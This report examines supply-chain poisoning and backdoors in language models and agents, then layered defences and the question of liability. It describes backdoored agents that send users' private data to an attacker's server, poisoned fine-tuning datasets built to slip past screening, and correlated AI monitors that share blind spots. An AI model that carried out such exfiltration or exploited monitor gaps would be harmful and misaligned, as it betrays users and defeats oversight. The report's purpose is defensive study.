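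When judging the web agent's actions, GPT-5 nano caught 89% of the malicious ones and GPT-5 mini caught them all, again with no false positives. Neither was usable in customer service, where nano flagged 59% of the harmless actions, and mini flagged 89% of them and missed every malicious one. The researchers think context explains the difference. A shop's AI assistant may have good reason to send a customer's address to an outside company, such as a courier. Whether it should depends on the customer's request and the rest of the conversation. Having a large model judge every action is also expensive.

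All these agents learned by copying examples, whereas developers now often add reinforcement learning. Boisvert and colleagues expect the backdoor to survive this added training, because an agent is rewarded for finishing its task whether or not it leaks data. The backdoor survived in Hu and colleagues' agents, which supports this expectation.

### Microsoft's work on coding agents

A coding agent can do more damage than a shop assistant because it runs commands. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a study Microsoft published on 12 November, describes how attacks on the post-training supply chain can hijack such agents. The attack can come through a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint used as the base model. One possible result is remote code execution, in which an attacker's program runs on the victim's machine.

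Two days earlier, Microsoft had published separate research on planting a backdoor without any training data. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the technique, called Lazarus, makes small changes directly to a finished model so that an agent executes the attacker's command when a trigger appears. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), changing fewer than ten neurons (small computing units inside the model) was enough. Microsoft also found that agents running on the most advanced models could spot the unusual edits.

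Even a perfect record of the training data would not reveal this kind of backdoor. If the attacker altered a model that the developer had already published, the enterprise could detect the change by comparing its copy's hash with the developer's. But hosting platforms also carry many versions that strangers have fine-tuned. Their parameters are supposed to differ from the original's, so a mismatched hash is not evidence of tampering.

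### Harmless data can weaken safety

Developers use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning can partly undo this even without an attacker. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning compromises the safety of models trained this way, even when users don't intend it to.

Later research has supported them. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites their study and three others for the finding that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely degrade a model's safety. The choice of examples matters too. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers selected the harmless examples that most resembled harmful ones in a model's internal representations or gradients. Fine-tuning on those examples weakened the model's safety behaviour. Researchers were still trying to explain the effect in autumn 2026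 (*When Safety Routing Breaks*, 2026).

Ordinary training examples contain almost no refusals, which may explain why fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse. If the supermarket chain fine-tunes its assistant on 5,000 conversations in which staff helped customers with whatever they asked, every example rewards helping. The parameters that produce refusals may then change, because nothing in the data trains the model to keep refusing. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text similarly disabled a safeguard.

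Screening the data can't prevent fine-tuning from weakening the model's refusals, because there is nothing harmful in the data to find. A malicious supplier could deliberately choose real, accurate, polite examples that weaken refusals. This would be very hard to prove, because a customer who read every example would find no fault.

The chain can still measure the damage fairly easily by giving the model the same set of dangerous requests before and after fine-tuning and counting the refusals. Ordinary prompting should reveal the change because, unlike a backdoor, it needs no secret trigger. A customer of a hosted service can run the test as well. A developer's safety results for the original model aren't enough, because the chain has since altered that model.

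### Whether fine-tuning services catch malicious datasets

A developer that sells fine-tuning can screen uploaded examples before training on them. Screening can catch openly harmful text, such as instructions for making a weapon, but it doesn't reliably catch a dataset designed to pass the screen.

*Safety Offset Learning* describes two ways to get past such defences. In the first, from 2024, the researchers disguised harmful requests and answers so that each example looked harmless. The second, from 2026, used only harmless requests and got past defences that protect just the first few words of a model's answer.

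Other experiments support this. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's publicly available service, and the company's checks did not stop them. In *Phantom Transfer*, GPT-4.1 picked up hidden preferences from answers that even fully informed filters couldn't tell from clean ones. Boisvert and colleagues tested guardrail models, which also screen for harmful content, and most missed nearly all of the poisoned examples.

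These experiments show that the checks can fail, but not how often. A service might still stop most malicious datasets, especially crude ones. Developers worry mainly about customers who want to remove a model's safeguards, while the supermarket chain worries that its own dataset contains something it doesn't know about, such as a rule that sends customers' addresses to a stranger. Software that looks for dangerous subjects is unlikely to flag an address.

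### Malicious files and malicious weights

People have already uploaded malicious models to public hosting platforms, but the documented cases mostly involve malicious code in the model file, not behaviour in the weights. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code, which is an ordinary program that runs on the user's computer, from a backdoor in the weights, which is behaviour the model has learned.

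Code can hide in a model file saved with pickle, a common way to save data in Python. Opening a pickle file can run instructions stored inside it, so a user may be attacked before the model produces any output. The security company JFrog reported malicious pickle files on public hubs in 2024, according to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026). The industry responded with scanners that check pickle files and with safetensors, a file format that stores the model's numbers without any code.

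These measures don't address behaviour in the weights. A safetensors file with a backdoor loads safely and passes the file scanner, because its weights look like any other model's. Microsoft's February scanner found most of the backdoors in its tests without knowing the trigger, although it covered a narrow range of them. *Model-as-a-Trojan* therefore overstates the problem when it asserts that nothing can detect such behaviour until the trigger appears.

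Some models also come with code that the user has to run to use or train them. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack that uses this code against enterprises that fine-tune a downloaded model on their own machines. During training, the code searches the enterprise's data for secrets such as passwords and makes it possible for an attacker to extract them from the model later. Keeping the data in-house doesn't prevent this, because the malicious code runs on the enterprise's own machines. The model's weights can be clean when the enterprise downloads them.

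Malicious weights can also steal training data. *Model-as-a-Trojan* cites a 2024 demonstration of pretrained models built to capture the data that later users fine-tune them on. It cites another in which poisoned adapters spread as users merged them into models and uploaded the results. An enterprise could download such a merged model from someone who did not know it was poisoned.

There is much less evidence of attacks through model weights outside the laboratory. Microsoft has not seen anyone use its neuron-editing technique in a real attack (Kobie, 2026, *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*). The case for worrying about compromised data suppliers also rests mainly on experiments.

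The lack of known cases of backdoored weights may partly reflect what people can find. A security company can scan every file on a hosting platform for malicious code and read any it finds to see what it does. Few people scan weights for backdoors, and a poisoned model behaves normally for almost everyone who uses it. An enterprise whose agent leaked customer data might also blame a stolen password or a prompt injection and never suspect the model. The lack of known cases is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but it is weaker evidence than a lack of known cases would be for malicious code.

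## Controls in layers, from data collection to operation

Filters, signatures and scanners each miss some attacks, so developers and enterprises combine them. With layered control, which engineers also call defence in depth, harm happens only if all the safeguards fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of nuclear power, where operators need reliable plants but also monitor them and prepare for emergencies.

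Two safeguards are layers against an attack only if the attack has to get past both. Checking the hash of a downloaded model doesn't add to a corpus filter's protection against poisoned text, because a model trained on that text still passes the check.

### How much a second layer adds

Suppose three layers each miss 20% of attacks. The share that gets past all of them is

P(first misses) × P(second misses what the first missed) × P(third misses what both missed).

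If the layers fail independently, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of attacks get past all three. If the second layer misses every attack that the first one missed, the share rises to 0.2 × 1 × 0.2 = 4%. The second layer then adds no protection, even though it catches 80% of attacks when tested alone.

This can easily happen with two text filters that look for the same signs, such as odd strings of characters. Suppose an attacker gets 1,250 poisoned documents into a crawl and 250 of them, written in ordinary prose, pass the first filter. An independent second filter would leave about 50. A second filter that also looks for odd strings would leave all 250, which was enough to create a backdoor in the gibberish experiment. A filter that flagged text added since the last crawl would be a better second layer, because fluent writing wouldn't help a document get past it.

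Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this effect for checks on agents' actions. The test set had 1,119 actions, and a good check would have stopped 560 of them. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules about the text of an action, and the others were language models acting as judges. The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 and one judge missed 10.5%. If their failures were independent, both would have missed 1.4% of the 560, and in the test both missed 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both have missed 1.1% if they failed independently, but both missed 5.2%.

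Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers, ln *P* / ln *g*, where *P* is the share of attacks that all the layers miss and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. The two judges were equivalent to ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 independent layers, so the second judge added roughly a third of a layer. The rules and the judge together were equivalent to about two independent layers.

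Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this especially among accurate models and models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. However, Yang found no clear advantage in using a second judge from another company. Some of the overlap in errors occurs because some cases are hard for every judge, and Yang's estimates of that share range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

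Enterprises should be particularly careful about using the same model as both an agent and that agent's monitor. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that systems built on the same model share blind spots. If the base model has a backdoor, the monitor could have it too.

### The layers

| Layer | What it can stop | What it misses | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of sources, with records of origin | Data from sources already known to be bad | Malicious text from a source with an accurate record | Data supplier, developer, enterprise for its own data |
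| Filters on training data | Known illegal images, hazardous subjects, some crude poison | Text that looks harmless | Data supplier, developer, enterprise for its own data |
| Hashes and signatures | Changes to a file after its publisher signed it | Poison already in the file | The publisher signs, anyone with the file checks |
| Scans of the finished model | Use of models with some kinds of backdoor | Triggers or behaviour that the scanner wasn't built to find | Developer, or anyone with the weights |
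| Safety tests after fine-tuning | Release of a model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests | Behaviour that needs a rare trigger | Enterprise, or a developer that hosts the model |
| Narrow permissions | Actions the agent has no need to take | Misuse of actions it does need | Enterprise |
| Human approval | Consequential actions that look wrong to a person | Actions that look normal, or that nobody reads properly | Enterprise |
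| Output checks | False statements that a trusted reference contradicts | Statements the reference doesn't cover | Enterprise, or the developer of a hosted model |
| Logs | Nothing directly, but they help people find and trace harm | Anything nobody recorded | Enterprise for its application, developer for a hosted model |
| Return to an earlier model, incident response | Further harm after discovery | Harm already done | Enterprise, with the developer's help for a hosted model |

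The operating controls, from permissions onwards, matter most to an enterprise that can't inspect the training data or the weights. Some work even when no one knows why the model misbehaved. For example, a ban on contacting unknown servers blocks the connection whether the instruction came from poisoned training data or from a web page the agent had just read. For deployed medical tools that retrieve documents or act as agents, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes malicious instructions in retrieved text as often more pressing than poisoned training data.

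### Permissions and approval

Natanzi and Tang recommend giving an agent only the tools it needs for its current task. They also suggest read-only access by default, limits on transactions and a list of network addresses the agent may contact. Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because a model with a backdoor may ignore an instruction in its prompt.

The backdoored agents that Boisvert and colleagues trained sent users' private data to an attacker's server. If the supermarket's assistant can contact only the chain's own systems and its courier, this attack fails even if nobody knows about the backdoor. The limit doesn't stop the assistant from misusing a permitted tool, for example by sending the courier to the wrong address. The chain can reduce that risk by making each tool accept only specific fields and checking their values. A refund tool might accept an order number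 and an amount, then pay only the card used for the order.

Permissions should also cover what passes between tools. An assistant may need to read web pages and send emails, but text on a web page shouldn't be able to make the assistant send one. Natanzi and Tang suggest that untrusted text may supply information or a draft, while separate software checks whether the user authorised the action.

Natanzi and Tang recommend human approval for permitted actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files, changing access rights or moving money. The person approving the action needs an accurate preview of it. For a refund, the payment software should display the amount and the recipient, because a compromised model could describe the payment misleadingly.

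People who must approve hundreds of routine actions will probably stop reading them. The chain could require approval only for refunds above £100 and cap the daily total of smaller ones. The smaller refunds would then go through without delay, and the cap would limit what a backdoor could cost the chain in a day.

An automated check that refers doubtful cases to a person also needs someone to receive them. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. It missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if those referrals are counted as stopped, and 9.8% if no human was there to stop them.

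### Checking outputs against a medical reference

An output check compares a model's answers with information from outside the model. Alber and colleagues tested one against poisoned training data in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary, describes the study as a simulated attack.

The researchers added AI-written false medical articles to copies of the Pile, a popular public training dataset. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. The 2,000 articles cost $5 to generate. Training on them led to 4.8% more harmful content, according to passages from the study that Tangermann quotes in *Poison the AI Well*.

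The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks routinely used to evaluate medical models. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for GPT-4o after fine-tuning on poisoned medical data. Changing the prompts and further training on instructions didn't undo the damage in Alber and colleagues' models, according to TechSpot.

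The researchers checked model outputs against a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as two terms linked by a relation, such as a drug that "treats" a disease. A program found the medical terms in an answer and compared the statements about them with the graph. NYU Langone, their hospital, reports that this check caught 91.9% of the malicious content from poisoned models and could run on consumer-grade hardware.

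The check also raised false alarms. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports its F1 score as 85.7%. F1 equals 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*), where *r* is the share of harmful items caught and *p* is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Since *r* was 91.9%, *p* was about 80%, so about one flag in five was wrong. That share would be higher in a hospital where harmful answers were rarer than in the test.

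A graph is a good second layer because it doesn't learn from the web pages that poisoned the model. A language model acting as a fact-checker might have trained on the same pages.

However, a graph can check only what it contains. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, tested a later check that used a graph of 3.4 million medical concepts. It left out any claim with a term it couldn't match to the graph, which could easily happen with a new drug. It also relied on GPT-4o to extract claims from each answer, so extraction mistakes affected every later step. Clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in faulty answers. The check identified these claims with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59, though the marked claim was among its five lowest-scoring ones 83.6% of the time.

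A model can also state a fact correctly and still act on a false version of it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false statements about capital cities. The models then answered yes-or-no questions, and a fixed rule used the answers to choose a capital from eight cards. After a medium dose of false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 direct tests. A check of the direct answers would have passed those 15 cases, yet they accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice changed from the true capital to the planted one.

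The same study used real Facebook posts that exaggerated the number of arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the posts claimed arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Some answers repeated the story without the false number, so a check for the number alone would have missed them.

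The supermarket chain could use its product database to check whether a recipe the assistant calls nut-free is nut-free. This check wouldn't reveal a planted preference for one brand of flour, because recommending that flour isn't a false statement. Alber and colleagues advised against using language models for diagnosis or treatment until better safeguards exist.

### Logs

When something goes wrong, an enterprise needs to know what the model read and did. Natanzi and Tang recommend logging the model version, the documents it retrieved, the details of each tool call, the decisions of any automated checks and the approvals people gave. The agent shouldn't be able to edit these records.

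The model version matters because a hosted service may not supply the one the customer expects. Yang requested a particular model as a judge, but the service used an older version for 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the substitution was a field that recorded the model used for each call.

Logs also create a privacy risk because they can contain customers' messages and addresses. Storing only a hash of each prompt reduces the risk, and Natanzi and Tang list prompt hashes among the useful records. But if a developer later announces that a certain phrase triggers a backdoor, the chain can't search the hashes for that phrase. It could keep the full text for a limited period, with restricted access, and then keep only the hashes.

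### Returning to an earlier model and responding to an incident

Suppose the chain fine-tunes its assistant every month and discovers in September that June's data was poisoned. It can go back to May's version if it kept the model files and the prompts and settings that worked with them. It also has to remove anything harmful that the later versions saved in the assistant's memory. If the base model itself had a backdoor, the chain needs a different base model, preferably one it has already tested.

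The developer of a hosted model decides how long earlier versions remain available. An enterprise that depends on such a model should find out in advance how long that is, or have another supplier's model ready. It can also limit the damage from a bad update by giving the new version to a small share of users first.

Natanzi and Tang recommend written plans for particular kinds of incident, including data leaks, unsafe use of tools and the discovery of poisoned data. If customers' addresses were going to an unknown server, the chain's staff might take these steps:

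1. Cut off the assistant's access to the network and to customer data.
2. Save the logs, the model files and the assistant's memory before changing anything.
3. Repeat the suspicious requests in a test system with no real data, with and without the documents the assistant had retrieved. If the behaviour disappears without the documents, a prompt injection is the likelier cause.
4. Repeat the requests on the base model. If it does the same thing, warn its developer, because other customers probably have the problem too.
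5. Search the logs for other affected customers, repair or replace the faulty part, and restore access gradually.

The tests in steps 3 and 4 can mislead, because a retrieved document may contain the trigger for a backdoor that the model learned in training. Staff should therefore test the same documents on an unrelated model before blaming a prompt injection.

### The objection about cost and false confidence

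Every layer takes money or time, and false alarms accumulate because any one layer can block a harmless item. If three layers each wrongly flag 5% of harmless items and their errors are independent, together they flag 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If all three flag the same harmless items, the total stays at 5%, but they are also likely to miss the same attacks.

The worry about false confidence is also justified. Yang's four judges each missed between 9.8% and 19.1% of the dangerous actions, counting referrals to a human as misses. Multiplying their miss rates predicts that all four would miss about 0.03% of these actions, but all four missed 3.4%, more than 100 times as many.

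Adding the fixed rules to the four judges cut the figure from 3.4% to 0.4%, so the objection applies much more to layers that duplicate each other than to layers in general. A layer's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it will add to the others. When Yang gave the rule layer extra rules for cloud computing, the layer missed 20% fewer dangerous actions, but the new rules caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges. Enterprises should test their safeguards together and drop any that catch nothing new.

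Even a joint test can overstate how well controls work. The actions in Yang's test didn't come from an attacker adapting to the checks, and the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a set of cases they weren't written for. Natanzi and Tang warn that an attacker can also exploit several parts of a system in turn. A malicious document might distort a summary, trigger a tool call and then hide the evidence in the agent's report.

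An enterprise with a limited budget should therefore start with safeguards that don't depend on recognising an attack. The supermarket chain would probably gain more from narrowing its assistant's permissions than from paying for a second AI judge.

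## Arguments over who should bear responsibility

A developer can filter its corpus, and an enterprise can narrow its assistant's permissions. That doesn't settle which of them should have prevented a particular harm, or who should pay for it. Suppose the supermarket chain's assistant has a backdoor and sends 5,000 customers' addresses to a stranger. People who ask who was responsible may mean any of these:

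- Who could have prevented the leak?
- Who had a duty to prevent it?
- Who has to compensate the customers?

The people who could act on a security problem, those with a duty to act and those who must pay for the harm can be different. Anyone who comes across a poisoned web page can report it, but a passing reader has no duty to. An insurer may have to pay for a leak it could not have prevented. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) draw a similar distinction in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* when they say that liability rules should define "who needs to act, remedy and possibly pay".

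Arguments about model security often shift from one of these questions to another. In Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, a security company executive complains that AI vendors answered almost every report of a flaw with "It's not our problem", because they considered themselves responsible only for the model. That answer describes the duties the vendors accept, but not whether they could have fixed the flaws cheaply. A 2025 article from ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, compares an AI system's user to a driver, who is responsible for any accident he causes. But being in control of the car doesn't necessarily make a driver responsible for an accident caused by brakes that left the factory faulty.

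A claim that developers should pay for harm can be mistaken for a claim that they are to blame. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that developers should be strictly liable for some harms, meaning that they should pay even if they took reasonable care, much as the owner of a pet tiger pays when it bites a neighbour. Under negligence, the main alternative, they would pay only for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. A person can therefore accept Weil's view without thinking that the developer did anything wrong.

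### The case for developers

The usual argument for holding developers responsible starts from the fact that enterprises can't see the pretraining data. Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, would place liability on whoever can best observe and manage risk across a whole AI system, and treats control over the training data as one sign of who that is.

A developer can hold the whole corpus and still not find the poisoned data in it. But access lets the developer do things nobody else can, such as comparing successive crawls, recording where each document came from, and searching the corpus once someone reports a trigger. This supports a duty to take those steps, but not a duty to guarantee a clean corpus, which no developer could honestly promise.

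Developers can also protect every customer with one repair. A comment under the LessWrong post *Principles for product liability with application to AI* points out that changing a design once spares all its users from having to be constantly careful. The commenter thinks this argument fails for malicious use, because an adversary can adapt to the new design, while users can avoid their own malice with almost no effort. Only the first reason applies to poisoning, since the attacker is usually a stranger and not the customer. Attackers will adapt to any filter, so the developer has to keep improving it, but that still takes far less work than having a thousand customers try to do the same.

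The last part of the argument is that developers should, in fairness, bear the risks of training on text nobody has read, because they profit from using more text than anyone could read. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, listed "ownership without liability" among four barriers to accountability in computing, and *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) applies these barriers to machine learning.

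Opponents reply that heavy liability could stop companies from making useful products. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, warns that AI companies may be unable to get insurance, and that only the richest could do without it. *How should AI liability work* points out that rocket launches and the COVID vaccine both had legal protection from liability. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites scholars who expect a few companies to dominate the market even without liability, but this is a weak reply because the paper accepts that liability would make it harder for new companies to enter.

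Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, makes a better argument in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which defends negligence as the main basis for developers' liability, partly because negligence takes more account of a risky activity's benefits to other people. Under that standard, a developer that had filtered and tested its model with reasonable care would not have to pay for a backdoor it missed. The fairness argument also applies to the supermarket, which presumably saves money on staff by using the assistant.

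### The case for enterprises

The chain chose the model, the task and the permissions. It could have prevented this leak by building a recipe assistant with no access to home addresses.

Choosing a model well is hard because poisoned and clean models can get the same test scores. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that enterprises are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. But a small company doesn't have to understand a model to deny it access to a database. The argument that enterprises are responsible for what they choose is therefore much stronger for the permissions they grant than for the model they pick.

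Enterprises also hold the fine-tuning data, but they may know too little about the original model to identify the risks they create by modifying it, according to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025). The original developer also can't predict every modification. Williams and colleagues expect regulators will need to make original developers reduce the risks from later modification, for example by building in safeguards or limiting what others can change. They would add duties for the companies that modify models only where those companies can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

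Their main concern is modification that makes a model more capable of harm or removes its safeguards, so the conclusion only partly applies to poisoned data. Restrictions by the original developer would not reveal to the chain that a data supplier had planted a backdoor in its 10,000 conversations. The chain can at least ask where the conversations came from and compare the model's behaviour before and after training on them.

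The third argument is that harm depends on how a model is used. A backdoor that sends out addresses does nothing in a program with no network connection. Kretschmer and colleagues give the example of a car park that uses AI to read licence plates. They say the developer should supply an update if the country changes its plates, but the car park is responsible if someone gets in with a fake plate. Similarly, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in 2024 that AI providers are unlikely to be the parties who can most cheaply prevent their users from breaking securities law. That example is a poor guide to backdoors, because the supermarket, unlike a user who breaks the law, doesn't know it is doing anything wrong.

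Segal objects that the person closest to an injury often only appears to be in control. A doctor or loan officer who relies on an AI system can't do much about risks built into it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly objects that supervisors can be liable for approving an agent's last step while the designer of the part that caused the error is not. This is a good reason not to blame the employee who approved the assistant's 400th refund of the day, but it is a weaker defence for the chain, because the chain decided to have one person approve that many.

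### Sharing the duty

Many people conclude that developers and enterprises should share responsibility, since both cases have some force. ISACA's article divides responsibility among the model's developer, the platform that sells the model and the customer, comparing them to a car's manufacturer, dealer and driver. Colorado's 2026 law divides fault between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026).

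Kretschmer and colleagues argue for joint liability when a system is updated continuously and the harm comes from an adversarial attack, such as injecting biased data. The company that deals with the user may be unable to repair the model, while the developer can't retrain it after every complaint. Joint liability would give them a reason to work together. They also argue that the developer should not be able to use contracts to shift its duty to correct unlawful outputs to its customers.

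The standard criticism of shared responsibility is that people neglect a duty when everyone holds it. Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands", and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) finds it worse in machine learning, where a finished system may contain work by many organisations. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), dividing a system into components lets each organisation answer for its own part and ignore harm elsewhere. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment.

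Sharing losses between two companies can weaken prevention even when everyone acts sensibly. Suppose one of them, a developer, could spend £600,000 on a safeguard that would reduce expected losses by £1 million. It would buy the safeguard if it had to pay for all the losses, but not if it had to pay for half, because it would then save only £500,000. Yet buying it would leave the two companies and their customers £400,000 better off in total.

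Making one party pay for everything is also a poor solution. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws on the economist Steven Shavell to argue that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will invest too little in doing so. One solution is to assign each party its own tasks and hold it fully responsible for them. If the developer had to scan the model and the chain had to restrict network access, neither could excuse its own omission by pointing to the other's.

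Someone then has to check that the responsible parties did their work. In Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap*, Wickey Wang proposes independent audit reports for each layer of the AI supply chain, like those cloud companies already give their customers. Audits are a better answer than a diagram of roles to the criticism about making security everyone's duty, because an auditor can find out that a scan never took place.

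### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi took it "as axiomatic" that the main function of accident law is to reduce the sum of two costs, as *Risk, Courts, and Agencies* recounts:

cost of accidents + cost of avoiding them.

A duty should usually fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, known in economics as the cheapest or least-cost avoider. Suppose a backdoor scan costs £20,000 and 1,000 enterprises use the same model. Scanning would cost £20 million in total if every enterprise did it, but only £20,000 if the developer did it once. However, one of those enterprises might spend only £2,000 to block its AI assistant's access to unknown servers, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do. The cheapest avoider can therefore differ from one precaution to another, even within one product.

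*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* cites several economic studies that find developers tend to be the cheapest avoiders, meaning the parties who can prevent harm at the lowest cost. Operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous and as the gap between what developers and operators know widens. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) modelled mathematically who should be liable for false statements by AI systems. They found that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system, and that the best rule may change as the technology develops. If the same holds for backdoors, making the supply chain pay for a backdoor that no monitoring could reveal would shift the cost without preventing the harm.

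Often neither side can detect the poisoning. If a limit on network access would still stop the leak, Calabresi's test assigns responsibility to the chain, as the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

Permissions don't help when the harm comes from something the assistant is supposed to do, such as telling customers which recipes contain nuts. If nobody can find the fault, the only sure way to avoid the harm is not to release or use the model. Ramakrishnan notes that courts can treat the release itself as negligent if the remaining risk is unreasonably large, even if nobody could have reduced it. If the risk is small and the model is useful, the release is probably reasonable, and under negligence the injured customer bears the loss.

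Segal would look instead for the party best able to learn about the risk and act on it, an idea that builds on Calabresi's later work with Jon Hirschoff. This test favors holding the developer responsible. A chain whose model gave a strange answer about allergies would probably treat it as an ordinary mistake, but a developer that hears from hundreds of customers might notice a pattern. Making the developer pay for undetectable backdoors would also give it a reason to fund better detectors.

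This approach has a serious problem. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability can discourage a company from investigating its product's dangers, because doing so creates evidence that injured people can use against it. He thinks strict liability would make this worse. A developer might then pay for research into backdoor detectors but avoid running them on its own released models. He concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to ensure that developers test properly, because lawsuits after the event can't do it alone.

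### A hosted model that nobody altered

The case for holding the developer responsible is strongest when the chain uses a hosted model without modifying it, because only the developer can inspect or repair it.

The chain is still responsible for what the assistant can access. If it gave a recipe assistant customers' addresses for no good reason, it is partly at fault, whoever planted the backdoor. Kretschmer and colleagues would make both companies liable for the leak. That seems right here, but less so if the chain had sensibly limited the assistant's access and the backdoor made the assistant misuse a tool it needed.

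### An open-weight model released free of charge

Some people think a developer who gives a model away should have less responsibility to its users. The White House's 2023 cybersecurity strategy took this view of software, saying that responsibility should not fall on the open-source developer of a component in someone else's commercial product. Kretschmer and colleagues put liability for open-source AI "first and foremost" on the company that adapts it.

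Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, disagrees in *Tainted Source Code* (2025). He compares free software with donated food and blood. US law doesn't excuse donors merely because they are generous, although legislatures have often protected them from claims unless they were negligent or, in some cases, grossly negligent. He also argues that making the companies that use free software do all the inspecting is impractical. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) extends the argument to free AI models. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) proposes holding them to the same standards as proprietary models, with a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial research.

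Price affects which law applies. Ramakrishnan explains that US product liability law probably doesn't cover a model released without any commercial motive, but negligence law does. He also worries that liability could encourage developers to release models openly, because if a criminal uses a downloaded model, there are no logs on the developer's servers and victims may struggle to prove which model it was. This matters less for a poisoned assistant, since the business using it has its own copy of the model and can show which one it used.

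Choi's position is more convincing for faults that were in the weights at release. The chain can't inspect the corpus whether or not it paid for the model, so a free release is a poor excuse for skipping checks that only the developer could make. After release, the case for holding the chain responsible is stronger, because only the chain can install a repaired version that the developer publishes. Kretschmer and colleagues' rule fits best when the company that adapted the model introduced the fault.

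### A fine-tuned model whose fault nobody can trace

Suppose the chain fine-tuned a downloaded model on conversations it bought from a data supplier, and the finished assistant leaks addresses. Boisvert and colleagues showed that a backdoor like this can come from either the base model or the fine-tuning data. Testing the base model may not settle which, because some models can barely use tools before fine-tuning, so the tests can't show that they would misuse tools afterwards.

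Missing evidence can make it impossible to trace an attack to its source. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) considers a malicious employee at a company that offers fine-tuning as a service. The employee could add poisoned examples to a customer's dataset and remove them after training. The customer would find nothing wrong with the dataset and could not detect the resulting backdoor without knowing its trigger.

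This is a problem for the customers whose addresses leaked, because someone who sues for negligence normally has to show that the defendant's carelessness probably caused the harm. Weil thinks this requirement will defeat many claims against AI developers and is another reason for strict liability. Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness, but the customers would still have to show that the fault came from the developer's model and not from the supplier's conversations.

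Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the rules of proof when those rules would shut out a whole class of deserving claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Calabresi, by then a judge, ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. In cases about the drug DES, patients often could not tell which company had made their pills, so courts let them claim damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share.

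The *Zuchowicz* rule would help assign responsibility if the developer had skipped its backdoor tests and everyone else in the supply chain had done what they should. If both sides had been careless, it would implicate both. If neither had, it would not help, because there would be no negligent act to start from. Market-share liability fits less well. The DES manufacturers sold the same drug, while a developer and a data supplier provide different things, and the size of their sales is no evidence of which one was poisoned.

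Blaming the more likely source of a backdoor gives odd results over many cases. Suppose that 30% of untraceable backdoors came from base models and 70% from fine-tuning data. A court following this rule would blame the fine-tuning data every time, and base model developers would never pay for their 30%. Dividing each loss 30 to 70 would be fairer on average, but nobody knows the real proportions.

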